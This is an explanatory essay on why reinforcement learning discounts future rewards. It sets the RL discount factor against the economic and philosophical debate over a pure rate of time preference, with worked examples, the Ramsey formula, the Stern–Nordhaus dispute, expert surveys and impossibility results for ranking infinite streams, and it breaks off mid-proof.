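# Why reinforcement learning discounts future rewards when philosophers and economists dispute time discounting

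## What are a discount factor and a pure rate of time preference?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring in reward. Many actions bring reward only after a delay, so the agent needs a way to weigh a reward now against a reward later. Usually, each reward is multiplied by a fixed number γ (gamma), typically a little below 1, once for every time step of delay before adding the rewards up. This number is the discount factor. Economists use a sum of the same form to add up human welfare over time, and the corresponding quantity in their sum is the pure rate of time preference. It has long been controversial because a positive rate means that a person's well-being counts for less merely because it comes later, an idea many philosophers and economists reject. An engineer who sets γ to 0.99 may not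 be thinking about that question.

### The agent's problem

The standard model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each possible next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that, given the current state and action, earlier history doesn't help predict what comes next.

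Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, uses a Markov decision process small enough to solve by hand. Each period, a manager either keeps or replaces a bus engine whose mileage is low or high. Keeping a low-mileage engine yields a reward of 1, and the engine then moves to high mileage with probability one half. Keeping a high-mileage engine yields 0.2 and leaves it at high mileage. Replacement costs 0.5 and guarantees low mileage next period. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. One policy here is to replace the engine at high mileage and otherwise keep it. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the same kind of model to language models, with the language model as the policy, a question as the starting state and a verifier's score as the reward.

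A reward belongs to a single step. What the agent has to maximise, on average, is the return, the discounted sum of all the rewards from some moment on:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

One branch of an example in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives rewards of 0, then 50, then −50. Without discounting, the return is 0. With γ = 0.9, we can calculate the return backwards from the last step, where it is −50. One step earlier it is 50 + 0.9 × (−50) = 5, and at the start it is 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. With γ = 0.5, the starting return rises to 12.5 because the heavier discount shrinks the later loss more than the gain.

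Another branch pays 8 at once and nothing afterwards. At γ = 0.9, this branch is the best choice. At γ = 0.5, the best choice is the delayed branch, which pays 50 and then brings a loss. At γ = 0.1, the immediate 8 is best again, because the delayed branch is worth only 4.5. The best choice switches at γ = 0.2 and γ = 0.8. So it's a little misleading to think that raising γ moves behaviour smoothly from short-sighted to far-sighted, since it changes which behaviour counts as best, sometimes more than once.

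Each backward step used the same rule, Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁. The value function V, which gives the expected return from each state under a policy, obeys a rule of the same kind. For the best policy it is the Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward for action a in state s, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that s′ comes next. For each action, the equation adds the immediate reward to the discounted average value of the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. The value of state s is the largest of these totals.

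For the bus engine at γ = 0.9, Rawat calculates a discounted value of 5.34 at low mileage and 4.31 at high mileage. Replacing a worn engine is narrowly better than keeping it, since replacing gives −0.5 + 0.9 × 5.34 = 4.31 and keeping gives 0.2 + 0.9 × 4.31 = 4.08. The same equations show that replacement has the higher discounted value only when γ is above roughly 0.61. Below that, the manager gets the higher discounted value by running the worn engine for ever.

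### How to read γ

When γ = 1, future rewards are not discounted. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) allows this for tasks that end, but requires γ < 1 for the discounted return of tasks that never end. With γ < 1, the infinite sum of discounted rewards is finite if the rewards are bounded. For example, *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) shows that a reward of 1 at every step forever, with γ = 0.9, adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

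The expression 1/(1 − γ) is also a rule of thumb for how far ahead the agent looks, called its effective horizon. At γ = 0.99, this is about 100 steps. A reward 100 steps away still has a weight of 0.37, and about 37% of the total weight lies beyond that point, so *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) understates what remains when it describes the later discounted rewards as very small. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines the horizon more strictly, as the number of steps after which all later rewards together can add no more than a chosen tolerance to the return, scaled so that the weights sum to 1. With rewards between 0 and 1, a tolerance of 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this horizon is 459 steps.

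The half-life, the delay over which the weight falls by half, is probably easier to picture. Its formula is ln 2/(−ln γ).

| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Half-life (steps) | Weight left after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 | about 10⁻⁴⁶ |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 0.00004 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 0.37 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 6,931 | 0.90 |

Small differences between these factors matter. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away has to be more than 20,000 times as large as an immediate one to count as much.

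The discount factor γ applies per step, and a step can be any length of time. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a system with 0.1-second steps, where γ = 0.95 means a horizon of 20 steps, or 2 seconds. If the same system ran at 100 steps a second with the same γ, the horizon would drop to 0.2 seconds. The programmer would have to raise γ to 0.995 to keep it at 2 seconds.

### The Ramsey formula

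Economists mostly use discount rates, while reinforcement learning researchers use discount factors. The discount factor for year t is the largest amount of consumption worth giving up today for a society to gain one unit of consumption in t years. The discount rate is the proportional rate at which that factor falls as t grows. The UK Treasury's *Green Book*, its manual for appraising public projects, long used a rate of 3.5% a year. *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* gave the factor for year t as (1/1.035)ᵗ, or about 0.36 after thirty years.

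A social discount rate like this one bundles several things together. The Ramsey formula, after the mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey, separates two of them:

r = δ + ηg

The left side, r, is the discount rate on consumption. On the right, δ (delta) is the pure rate of time preference, the yearly proportional fall in the weight given to welfare itself. The growth rate of consumption per head is g, and η (eta) measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If η is 1 at every level of consumption, doubling a person's consumption halves the benefit they get from one more pound.

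Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, derives the formula by considering a planner who maximises the discounted sum of everyone's welfare. An extra unit of consumption in year t increases this sum by the welfare it produces multiplied by the weight on welfare in that year. The weight falls at rate δ, and the welfare from the unit falls at rate ηg because later recipients are richer. Their product therefore falls at the sum of the two rates, δ + ηg.

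*Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026) sets out the Treasury's old parameters: δ = 0.5%, η = 1 and g = 2%. The formula gives 0.5% + 1 × 2% = 2.5%, and the Treasury added 1% for catastrophic risk to reach 3.5%. Pure time preference made up only 0.5 percentage points of that rate. In November 2026 the government cut the headline rate to 3% (University of York, 2026). Freeman and Groom's review, which led to the cut, had recommended a lower g, a higher η and an allowance for rare disasters, but had left δ at 0.5%.

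Pure time preference, δ, may account for only a small part of a disagreement about "the discount rate." Greaves traces the disagreement between the economists Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus over how much climate action is worth its cost almost entirely to their discount rates. Stern's was 0.1% + 1 × 1.3% = 1.4%, and Nordhaus's was 1% + 2 × 2% = 5%. A benefit a century away keeps about a quarter of its weight at Stern's rate and less than a hundredth at Nordhaus's. Only 0.9 of the 3.6 percentage points between the two rates comes from δ, and the rest comes from growth and η.

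### Pure and impure discounting

Someone who gives the welfare of later people full weight can still have reasons to discount the goods those people will receive, such as economic growth and risk. If a promised benefit has a 1% chance each year of falling through, multiplying it by 0.99 for each year of waiting gives its expected size.

Another reason to discount is opportunity cost. At a real return of 2%, £100 today becomes about £122 in ten years, so £110 in ten years is worth less than £100 today, however much one values the people alive then. Greaves points out that we use the Ramsey rate to judge whether a project is better than consuming the money now, and the market return on capital to judge whether it is better than another investment. A project can easily be better than consumption but worse than another investment.

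Discounting for growth, risk or lost returns is impure discounting. Pure discounting takes weight off welfare for its date alone.

Health is closer to welfare than money is, and Britain's old *Green Book* discounted health benefits at 1.5% instead of the standard 3.5%. It left out the 2% growth term on the argument that this term had no relevance to health. Freeman and Groom want to abolish the separate rate. They would convert health into money, let its price rise (2% a year would be an acceptable default), and then discount it at the same rate as everything else. They note that this makes no material difference to the result under the old parameters. An appraisal can therefore adjust either the amount or the rate for growth, but not both.

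### Why γ has the form of a pure rate

With reward there is no conversion left to make. By construction, reward is the quantity that the agent has to maximise, and not a good that produces it. Compare the two sums, with time in steps:

- Planner: Σ (weight on welfare at t) × (welfare at t)
- Agent: Σ γᵗ × (reward at t)

If the planner's pure rate is constant, the weights have the same form, with δ = −ln γ per step, so a γ of 0.99 is a pure rate of about 1% per step. The agent's sum has no separate term for growth, because a designer who thinks the hundredth coin matters less than the first can build that into the reward function. The discount factor then applies to the reward itself, not to the coins. At ten steps a second, γ = 0.99 halves the weight of reward about every seven seconds, while the Treasury's δ of 0.5% a year takes about 139 years to halve the weight of welfare.

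The likeness is only in form, though, and the formula doesn't show whether a particular γ expresses a judgement about what is valuable, a belief about what is likely to happen, or a computational convenience. In the bus engine example, the rewards are something like profits, so a firm that discounts them may only be allowing for what the money could earn elsewhere. In that case, opportunity cost takes the place of the pure rate in the formula. Or the firm may expect a one-in-ten chance each period that the bus route will close, which would give γ = 0.9. Or somebody may have picked 0.9 because it makes the equations easier to solve. Rawat notes that economists treat the factor as a fact about someone's preferences, while in reinforcement learning it is often a tuning parameter that the user chooses.

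### What is in dispute

The oldest dispute is over whether to discount welfare at all. Opponents argue that we should be impartial between people who live at different times. Defenders reply that some partiality is morally permissible, and that a zero rate could require huge sacrifices from the present generation.

People who accept discounting still disagree about its shape. A fixed γ reduces a reward's value by the same proportion for each step of delay. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* cites evidence from psychology, economics and neuroscience that humans and animals seem to discount hyperbolically, at a rate that falls with delay. The philosopher Craig Callender argues that this pattern is often perfectly rational, contrary to the conventional view that it is irrational.

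Reinforcement learning researchers also disagree about whether γ is part of the goal or part of the method for reaching it. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* places it in the objective, and researchers commonly include it in the definition of the MDP. But Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, observes that the motive for constant discounting has historically been practical. Some practices fit that motive better than they fit the definition. Practitioners often discount even in episodic tasks, where the undiscounted sum would be finite anyway. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* keeps γ below 1 for its analysis but also considers γ = 1 when it defines accuracy.

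How one judges an agent depends on whether γ is part of its goal or only a device for finding a policy that does well over the long run. At γ = 0.6, the bus manager never replaces the worn engine. That policy is right if γ is part of the goal. If γ is only a device, the policy is wrong, because keeping the worn engine brings in 0.2 per period forever, while replacing it whenever it wears out would average 0.5.

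## Should later welfare count for less because it is later?

Moral philosophers broadly agree that δ, the pure rate of time preference, should be zero. Mogensen reports this agreement in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?* and disputes the shared view. Economists are more divided. Most of the argument concerns public policy, where the people who pay for a benefit may die before anyone enjoys it. But people also discount their own later welfare, and a reason for discounting that holds within one life may not hold between generations.

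### The argument from impartiality

In *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick (1907) began with a single life. He held that a person's good is a whole whose parts fall at different moments, and that coming earlier or later makes no difference by itself: "Hereafter as such is to be regarded neither less nor more than Now." He allowed that a present good may be preferable because it is more certain, and that a week ten years from now may matter more than a week today if the person will by then have more means or a greater capacity for happiness.

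He then treated everyone's good in the same way, as a whole made up of each individual's good. He wrote that, from the point of view of the universe, no individual's good is more important than anyone else's. It follows that the time at which someone lives cannot affect the value of their happiness, although we are less certain how our actions will affect later people, or even whether those people will exist.

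For people who live at different times, the argument runs:

1. Equal amounts of welfare matter equally, whoever has them, unless some relevant difference justifies unequal weights.
2. The date at which a person lives is not a relevant difference.
3. A positive δ gives unequal weights because of the date alone.
4. Therefore δ should be zero.

Step 3 is true by definition, so the argument depends mostly on the claim that dates are irrelevant. Greaves gives the example of curing a headache. If we hold fixed the sufferer's psychology, circumstances and deservingness, it is hard to see how the value of the cure could depend on the year. The philosopher Simon Caney, whom Mogensen quotes, adds that a person's place in time doesn't make her needs less pressing or her less deserving. The point is stronger for graver harms, such as the accidental deaths from escaped radiation that Parfit mentions in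 *Energy Policy and the Further Future* among the things we may impose on our successors. With δ at 1% a year, one death from a leak today would count for as much as about 145 deaths from the same waste in 500 years.

Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to weakness of imagination. The economist Arthur Pigou likewise wrote of our "irrational discounting." Weakness of imagination may explain why people discount, but that doesn't by itself show that discounting is a mistake, so the claim that welfare counts equally whatever its date needs a separate argument. A parent's special concern for her own child also has a psychological explanation, and few people think the explanation discredits the concern.

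Support for a zero rate does not seem to be limited to utilitarians, though Nordhaus has complained that the idea comes out of the British utilitarian tradition, with all its baggage. John Rawls, probably the best-known critic of utilitarianism in the twentieth century, thought pure time preference could not justify giving future well-being less weight, and Caney rejects utilitarianism as well. One can accept the four steps above without believing that anyone has a duty to maximise total welfare.

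Greaves sets out two more arguments. They matter because someone can deny that dates are irrelevant without contradicting herself. One, from the economist Tyler Cowen, uses the Pareto principle, which holds that an outcome is better if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. Suppose Sarah could live either in this century or in the next, and her life would go slightly better in the next, with nobody else's welfare affected. By the Pareto principle, it is better if she lives later. But with δ at 1%, a life a hundred years later has to contain about 2.7 times as much welfare to count equally, so the discounted sum is lower if she lives later.

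Another argument against discounting is that if weights fall steadily with the date, a death two centuries ago was about seven times as bad as a death today. A discounter can avoid this by discounting only what lies in the future of whoever is judging, but then her judgements change as time passes. Greaves's example is Ben, whose future pleasures lose 60% of their weight with each day of delay. On Monday he can choose one doughnut on Tuesday or two on Wednesday. He values the two at only 0.8 times as much as the one, so he chooses the one. By Wednesday neither day is in the future, so he values all the doughnuts equally and wishes he had chosen two. He could have foreseen this regret on Monday. Greaves thinks this is arguably less bad than making a plan one expects to reverse, since by Wednesday Ben can no longer change his choice.

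### One's own future

Sidgwick knew that his principle for a single life could be questioned. An egoist may ask why he should give up his own happiness for the greater happiness of another person. Sidgwick replied that we may equally ask the egoist why he should give up a present pleasure for a greater one in the future. He asked why, if the self is only a series of connected feelings, as David Hume thought, one part of the series should care about another part any more than about someone else's series. Sidgwick didn't press the question, because people ordinarily see no need for a reason to pursue their own interest.

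Later philosophers did argue that you can reasonably care less about what happens to you in the distant future because less of you will be left then. Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, thinks this is roughly the best justification of time discounting. Memories fade, and plans and character change, so the direct psychological links between you now and you in forty years are weaker than those between you now and you next week. Philosophers call these links connectedness, and overlapping chains of them continuity. The standard version of the argument treats both as reasons to care about your future. Ahmed argues that this version can justify only a kind of discounting that other people can exploit, and that such discounting is therefore irrational.

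Even if a better version of the argument escapes this objection, its discount depends on how much a person changes rather than on the date. Someone who changes a great deal in five years would have reason to discount those years heavily, while someone who hardly changes would have almost none. (Callender doubts that pure and impure discounting can be separated this cleanly.) The argument also doesn't extend to other people. My neighbour is not me now and won't be me next year, so the argument gives me no reason to give her welfare next year less weight than her welfare now. Nor does the fact that I won't exist in 2150 give me a reason to discount the welfare of people alive then.

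Another defence of discounting within a life is that a preference can count even if nothing justifies it. Marginal Revolution's *Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible* (2019), a post on an economics blog, appeals to preference utilitarianism, which measures how well things go by how far people get what they want. The post concedes that a preference for the near future is arguably groundless and irrational, but the theory still counts it. Caring about the Knicks, a basketball team, has no external justification either, and the theory counts that too. If someone prefers a smaller pleasure this year to a larger one next year, then on this theory there is something good about her getting the smaller one.

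This defence may not settle the question even within one person's life. A woman may prefer to spend at 30 and wish at 70 that she had saved. Both preferences are hers, so the theory needs a further reason to favour the earlier one. The defence is weaker between generations, as Marginal Revolution accepts, because different people are affected. If I want a benefit to go to me and not to my great-granddaughter, my preference is about how to divide things between two people, and she will have a preference about that too.

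### Partiality towards people who are near

Most of us think it is permissible to care more about our friends and family than about strangers. The economist Kenneth Arrow and others have argued that a positive δ is the same kind of permissible partiality, applied across time. On this view, full impartiality may be a moral ideal, but morality doesn't require it.

Cowen and Parfit, and several later writers, reply that this confuses how good an outcome is with what we have to do about it. I can believe that a stranger's child matters exactly as much as mine and still think I may save mine first. Similarly, someone can hold that welfare in 2150 is as valuable as welfare now and deny any duty to maximise the total. Greaves gives the defender's answer, that the discounted sum is meant to rank options by how advisable they are for us, given whom we may favour, rather than by their impartial value.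 This also answers Sarah's case, since the Pareto principle concerns which outcome is better. But the defender must still explain why a single sum with falling weights is a good way to represent permissible partiality. The critics would keep the impartial sum and add separate principles about how far people may favour their own.

Mogensen tries to provide that explanation with what he calls discounting for kinship. The next generation are our children, or at least our nephews and nieces. We may be strongly partial to them, somewhat less partial to our grandchildren, and less again to each later generation. Time matters only because later generations are usually less closely related to us.

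One of Parfit's two objections to using special relationships to justify a standard discount rate was that they make no difference when we are inflicting grave harms. Mogensen answers with the trolley problem, in which a bystander can save five people by diverting a runaway trolley onto a track where it will kill one. Many people who think this permissible would reconsider if the one were the bystander's own child, so special relationships do seem to matter to the ethics of harm. He also points out that a large policy changes who will be born. After a few centuries, everyone alive may be someone who would not have existed under the alternative policy, and on some accounts the policy has therefore harmed none of them. I think this second answer is weaker if it is meant to show that we may discount their suffering. Mogensen himself holds that their welfare matters morally.

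Parfit also objected to the shape of the discount. He argued that we owe some concern to everyone and extra concern to our kin. The extra concern can shrink to nothing, but the basic concern remains. A constant δ therefore gives the wrong weights, because it eventually makes our own descendants count for less than strangers alive today. Mogensen accepts that the rate has to fall towards zero but denies that this is a problem. A falling rate means that later generations will disagree with our plans, but they are different people with different loyalties, and he sees no reason why a society should have the consistency over time that we may expect of one person.

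Partiality toward relatives can justify only limited discounting. At a constant 1.5% a year, one person's welfare today counts for as much as that of 1,710 people in 500 years. Mogensen argues that only someone who put a relative's welfare above that of 1,710 living strangers could accept this ratio, which seems to him excessive loyalty to kin. If a parent gives her own child ten times the weight of a stranger, then no descendant can count for less than a stranger does, which is a tenth as much as the child. A 1.5% rate puts descendants below that minimum after about 155 years.

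Kinship also gives no reason to discount the welfare of people who aren't our descendants because they live later. Many citizens of rich countries are no more related to the poor of Bangladesh today than to the poor of Bangladesh in a century. When they choose between funding development now and preventing later climate damage, the appropriate δ would be zero. Since everyone has different relatives, kinship would not give a government a single rate to use.

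Mogensen responds by changing who does the discounting. He argues that climate policy is a decision for "the world community now," and that the next generation are the children of that community. He gives the example of two mothers, Hiroko and Nadezhda, who can save two of three drowning people only by working together. The three are Hiroko's son, Nadezhda's daughter and a stranger to both mothers. Neither mother alone has a reason to prefer saving the son and daughter as a pair, since each cares specially about only one of them, but together they have most reason to save those two. If all of living humanity is the agent, no living person is a stranger to it, and the comparison with 1,710 strangers no longer applies.

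This is probably the best defence of a positive δ, but Mogensen leaves open whether the world community consists of people or of states, and whether a group with no procedure for making decisions can have reasons at all. If the argument succeeds, it supports a rate that starts above zero and declines over some generations, not one that stays constant for ever.

### What a zero rate would demand

Ramsey rejected discounting and worked out how much people should save without it. Under his rule, the amount saved each year, multiplied by the marginal utility of money, should equal the gap between the highest obtainable rate of enjoyment, which he called bliss, and the present rate. In his example, a family with £500 a year gets a utility of 3 from spending £200, and bliss is 8, so the gap is 5. At that level of spending, an extra pound adds about 1/60 of a unit of utility. Saving the other £300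 satisfies the rule, because 300 × 1/60 = 5. The family should therefore save 60% of its income, which Ramsey admitted was far more than anyone would normally suggest.

Arrow later calculated that, under seemingly plausible assumptions, a δ of zero would require us to save over two thirds of our income. He took this as a reason for a positive δ. Greaves observes that this demand is odder than the one utilitarianism is often criticized for making, that the rich give most of their money to poorer people, because if growth continues, our savings will go to people richer than we are.

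A stripped-down model shows where such numbers come from. Suppose that all income is the return on capital, at a constant rate r, and that η, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, is constant too. On the best plan, the Ramsey formula r = δ + ηg holds, so consumption grows at g = (r − δ)/η. Capital has to grow at the same rate to support it. Saving is then g times the capital stock and income is r times the capital stock, so the share of income saved is g/r:

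share saved = (1 − δ/r)/η

With δ at zero, the share is simply 1/η, or two thirds when η is 1.5. For a return of 4%, the formula gives:

| | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.1% | 97.5% | 49% |
| δ = 1% | 75% | 37.5% |

The top left figure is absurd, and with δ at exactly zero and η at 1 there is no best plan, an early example of the problems infinite sums cause. Raising δ to 1% still leaves people saving three quarters of their income, while doubling η reduces saving more. Several economists, including Partha Dasgupta, therefore respond to Arrow's problem by keeping δ at zero and assuming that extra consumption loses its value faster. Others point out that technical progress, which the model omits, makes later people richer without our help and so reduces how much we should save for them.

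Discounting is also a poorly targeted response to the worry that one generation may have to sacrifice too much. A limit on sacrifice would address that worry directly. A positive δ reduces the weight of all later welfare, even when a small expense now would prevent a disaster later, or when the people affected will be poorer than we are.

### Preferences, markets and democracy

*Choosing the Future* (Millner and Heal, 2021) describes two dominant approaches to social discounting, one that starts from market prices and one that starts from ethics between generations. Nordhaus, the best-known defender of the market approach, holds that the discount rate on goods is the real return on capital, which we can in principle observe. He cited returns of around 6%, while Stern had chosen 1.4% in the *Stern Review*, his 2006 report on climate change for the British government. Nordhaus thought Stern's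 choice let a philosopher's preference override everyone else's, and he accused the review of taking the vantage point of a world social planner, "perhaps stoking the dying embers of the British Empire." The economist Martin Weitzman made a similar charge of paternalism.

One argument for using market rates is opportunity cost, which is a reason to discount money, not welfare. The argument that bears on δ appeals to democracy. It holds that people's saving and borrowing show how much they are willing to give up for the future, and that a democratic government should respect that.

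The appeal has several weaknesses, most of which Greaves lists. People's discounting of their own future welfare reflects how they want to arrange their own lives, and isn't evidence of how they think a government should treat people who don't exist yet. Greaves cites Nordhaus himself among those who accept this distinction. If the preference is irrational, as many think, it's unclear that a government should follow it even for its own citizens. Market rates also reflect private returns to investors, which omit costs that fall on others, such as pollution, and future people can't take part in the markets that set those rates.

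The underlying disagreement is about what a government is for. The economist Stephen Marglin took it as an axiom that a democratic government reflects only the preferences of its present citizens. Pigou thought the state was also a trustee for unborn generations, with a duty to protect them against our preference for ourselves. Cowen and Parfit, and the philosopher John Broome, give a different reply to the charge of paternalism. They argue that a document like the *Stern Review* contributes to democratic debate and that voters and governments can reject it, so arguing for a low rate doesn't override anybody.

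Even if markets were perfect, a market return would give us at most the sum δ + ηg. Nordhaus pointed out that if the true return were 4%, then Stern's growth rate of 1.3% and his η of 1 would require a δ of 2.7%. But the same return is equally consistent with Stern's δ of 0.1% and an η of 3. So we can't tell from the return, even if we measure it perfectly, whether people care less about later welfare or just expect to be richer.

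### Stern and Nordhaus in numbers

Stern accepted the ethical case for a pure rate of zero, and set δ at 0.1% to account for the yearly risk that something other than climate change wipes humanity out. *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk* also defends a positive rate on grounds of risk. With continuous compounding, the present weight of a harm t years away is e^(−rt). The table applies this to climate damage worth £1 million in 100 years, and the two middle rows swap some of the parameters.

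| Parameters | δ + η × g | Present weight |
|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% + 1 × 1.3% = 1.4% | £247,000 |
| Stern, with Nordhaus's δ | 1% + 1 × 1.3% = 2.3% | £100,000 |
| Stern, with Nordhaus's η and g | 0.1% + 2 × 2% = 4.1% | £17,000 |
| Nordhaus | 1% + 2 × 2% = 5% | £6,700 |

Stern would pay about 37 times as much as Nordhaus to prevent the same damage. The difference in δ accounts for a factor of about 2.5, and the differences in η and g for a factor of about 15. Sources differ slightly on Nordhaus's figures. Mogensen gives Nordhaus's δ as 1.5%. If the other parameters are unchanged, δ would then account for about a third of the percentage-point gap between the two discount rates, instead of a quarter.

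A reader who agrees with Stern on the ethics of time could still end up close to Nordhaus on climate policy. A 2005 French government report came close to this. According to Greaves, it set δ to zero, η to 2 and g to 2%, which gave a discount rate of 4% for the first thirty years.

If the harm is a loss of welfare rather than money, the growth term drops out, because it only adjusts for an extra pound adding less welfare when people are richer. The whole disagreement then comes from δ. A unit of suffering in 100 years keeps 90% of its weight at Stern's δ and 37% at Nordhaus's.

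### What the experts recommend

In 2014 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reported a broad consensus for a pure rate of zero or near zero. Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Discounting disentangled* by surveying experts. They identified 627 people who had published on discounting in leading economics journals since 2000, and used 197 responses in their main analysis. They asked respondents to imagine advising an international organisation on public projects with consequences for later generations. Respondents recommended a single global value, for horizons of more than 100 years, for each part of the Ramsey formula, including the "rate of societal pure time preference (or utility discount rate)."

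The 180 economists working on the subject who gave a figure for δ chose values from 0 to 8%. The most common answer was 0, the median was 0.5% and the mean was 1.1%. A minority of 38% chose a value between 0 and 0.1%, which is roughly the position of Ramsey and Stern. Drupp and colleagues could not confirm the IPCC's consensus.

Nesje, Drupp and colleagues later asked philosophers the same questions for *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate*. They found 46 philosophers with relevant publications, and 29 of them replied.

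| | Economists | Philosophers |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 197 | 29 |
| Mean δ | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| Median δ | 0.5% | 0% |
| Share recommending δ = 0 | 25% | 64% |
| Mean social discount rate | 2.27% | 2.27% |
| Median social discount rate | 2.0% | 2.4% |

The philosophers' answers on δ were lower, and the difference was statistically significant, but only 15 philosophers gave any numbers. As few as 10 answered some questions. Those who objected to the whole framework were presumably the least likely to give a figure for δ. Most of the philosophers who answered said zero, but a few high answers raised their mean to 0.9%.

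The agreement on the overall rate is more surprising. All but one of the philosophers, and 77% of the economists, would be comfortable recommending 2%. Nesje and colleagues also ran a climate model with each group's median values for δ and η. Both runs produced about 1.4°C of warming by the end of the century, because the philosophers' lower δ came with a higher η and the two differences nearly cancelled out.

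Among both economists and philosophers, the most common reason for choosing a rate above zero was the risk that future society won't exist, so a positive answer doesn't necessarily show support for pure time preference. One economist commented that δ should probably include some catastrophic risk, "0.2% or so." Some economists deferred to individuals' own preferences. One philosopher thought that giving more weight to those "nearer and dearer to us" was acceptable and often required, and used the Confucian idea of differentiated love to support a rate that falls to zero within a few generations. None of the economists' comments mentioned this kind of partiality.

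Most experts did not get their overall discount rate by putting their own δ into the Ramsey formula. When Drupp and colleagues put the economists' parameters into the formula, the average was 3.48%, higher than the 2.27% the economists had recommended. Many had allowed for things the simple formula leaves out, such as uncertainty about growth and the increasing scarcity of nature. Freeman and Groom, who worked on both surveys, kept a δ of 0.5% for the British Treasury. This is the economists' median, but the most common answer in both professions was zero.

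## Can an endless stream of rewards be valued without discounting?

Setting δ to zero creates a new problem if the future has no end. An agent that earns a reward of 1 at every step forever has an infinite undiscounted return, and so does an agent that earns 2 at every step, even though the second agent is plainly doing better. If rewards alternate between 1 and −1, the sum does not converge, because the running total alternates between 1 and 0.

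Discounting removes the problem. If no reward is larger than R in size, the return can't be larger than

R + γR + γ²R + … = R/(1 − γ)

At γ = 0.99 the two agents have returns of 100 and 200. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) gives finite returns as one reason researchers usually discount in continuing tasks, which go on without end. It is probably the reason practitioners give most often.

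The bound only holds if rewards don't keep growing. If they grow by 2% a step, a γ of 0.99 isn't enough, because the discounted rewards still grow by about 1% a step. The argument also doesn't justify using powers of γ in particular, since any weights with a finite sum would work. Hyperbolic weights fail, as Naik and colleagues note, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, but the weights 1, 1/4, 1/9, … would work because they sum to about 1.64.

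### What economists proved

Economists had met the same problem decades earlier. Ramsey called discounting indefensible and still used a discount rate in part of his work on saving. Lauwers (2014), in *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams*, explains that the undiscounted total gives no unique answer when many savings plans all reach infinity. Later economists asked whether some cleverer rule than adding up could rank infinite streams of welfare while treating all dates alike. Much of their work uses two conditions:

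- **Finite anonymity:** swapping the welfare of any two dates leaves a stream exactly as good as it was.
- **Strong Pareto:** the Pareto principle applied to dates, so that a stream that is better at some date and worse at none is better overall.

Finite anonymity implies that (0, 5, 1, 1, 1, …) is as good as (5, 0, 1, 1, 1, …). Strong Pareto implies that (5, 1, 1, 1, 1, …) is better than (5, 0, 1, 1, 1, …), and so it is better than (0, 5, 1, 1, 1, …) too. Discounting satisfies strong Pareto but violates finite anonymity, because moving the 5 to a later date lowers the discounted sum.

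The economist Tjalling Koopmans derived impatience from other assumptions about how consumption programmes are ranked. *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (Koopmans, 1960) assumes that the ranking is continuous and sensitive to what happens early on, that consumption in different periods doesn't interact, and that a best and a worst programme exist. It also assumes stationarity, a condition on what happens when outcomes are delayed. Together, these postulates imply impatience, at least for certain broad classes of programmes. In 1972, Koopmans derived the full discounted sum from similar axioms, with a discount factor strictly between 0 and 1. The axioms don't determine the factor, so they support 0.5 as much as 0.9999.

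Koopmans did not welcome this result. In his contribution to *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, a volume of the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, he started from the view that a unit increase in consumption per worker is equally welcome in any future decade, but reported that his earlier work was an obstacle to this view. In his Nobel lecture, quoted by Lauwers, he called the effect of a positive discount rate on distant generations "Perhaps a pity, but not a sin."

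Diamond (1965), in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, showed that if welfare at each date lies between 0 and 1, no complete ranking of infinite welfare streams satisfies finite anonymity, strong Pareto and continuity together. Continuity here means, roughly, that changing welfare at every date by a tiny amount can't drastically change a stream's place in the ranking.

The streams (1, 0, 0, 0, …) and (0, ε, ε, ε, …), where ε is a small gain that lasts forever, show why continuity causes trouble. If we add up welfare with equal weights, the second stream eventually has the larger total for any positive ε, however small, but the first is better when ε is exactly zero, so the ranking jumps. With γ = 0.99 there is no jump, because the second stream becomes better only once ε passes about 0.01.

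One can reasonably reject continuity. Lauwers calls it a rather technical condition and points out that it depends on how we measure the distance between streams. With one measure, every ranking counts as continuous. So Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra dropped continuity in 2003 and asked only for a numerical score that is higher for better streams, as a return is. They proved that no such score satisfies finite anonymity and strong Pareto. The proof needs only streams of 0s and 1s:

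1. List all the fractions between 0 and 1, and attach the first fraction to date 1, the second to date 2, and so on.
2. For any real number p between 0 and 1, let x(p) be the stream with a 1 at every date whose fraction is below p, and a 0 elsewhere. Change one of its 0s to a 1 and call the new stream y(p). By strong Pareto, y(p) has a higher score than x(p), so there is a gap between the two scores.
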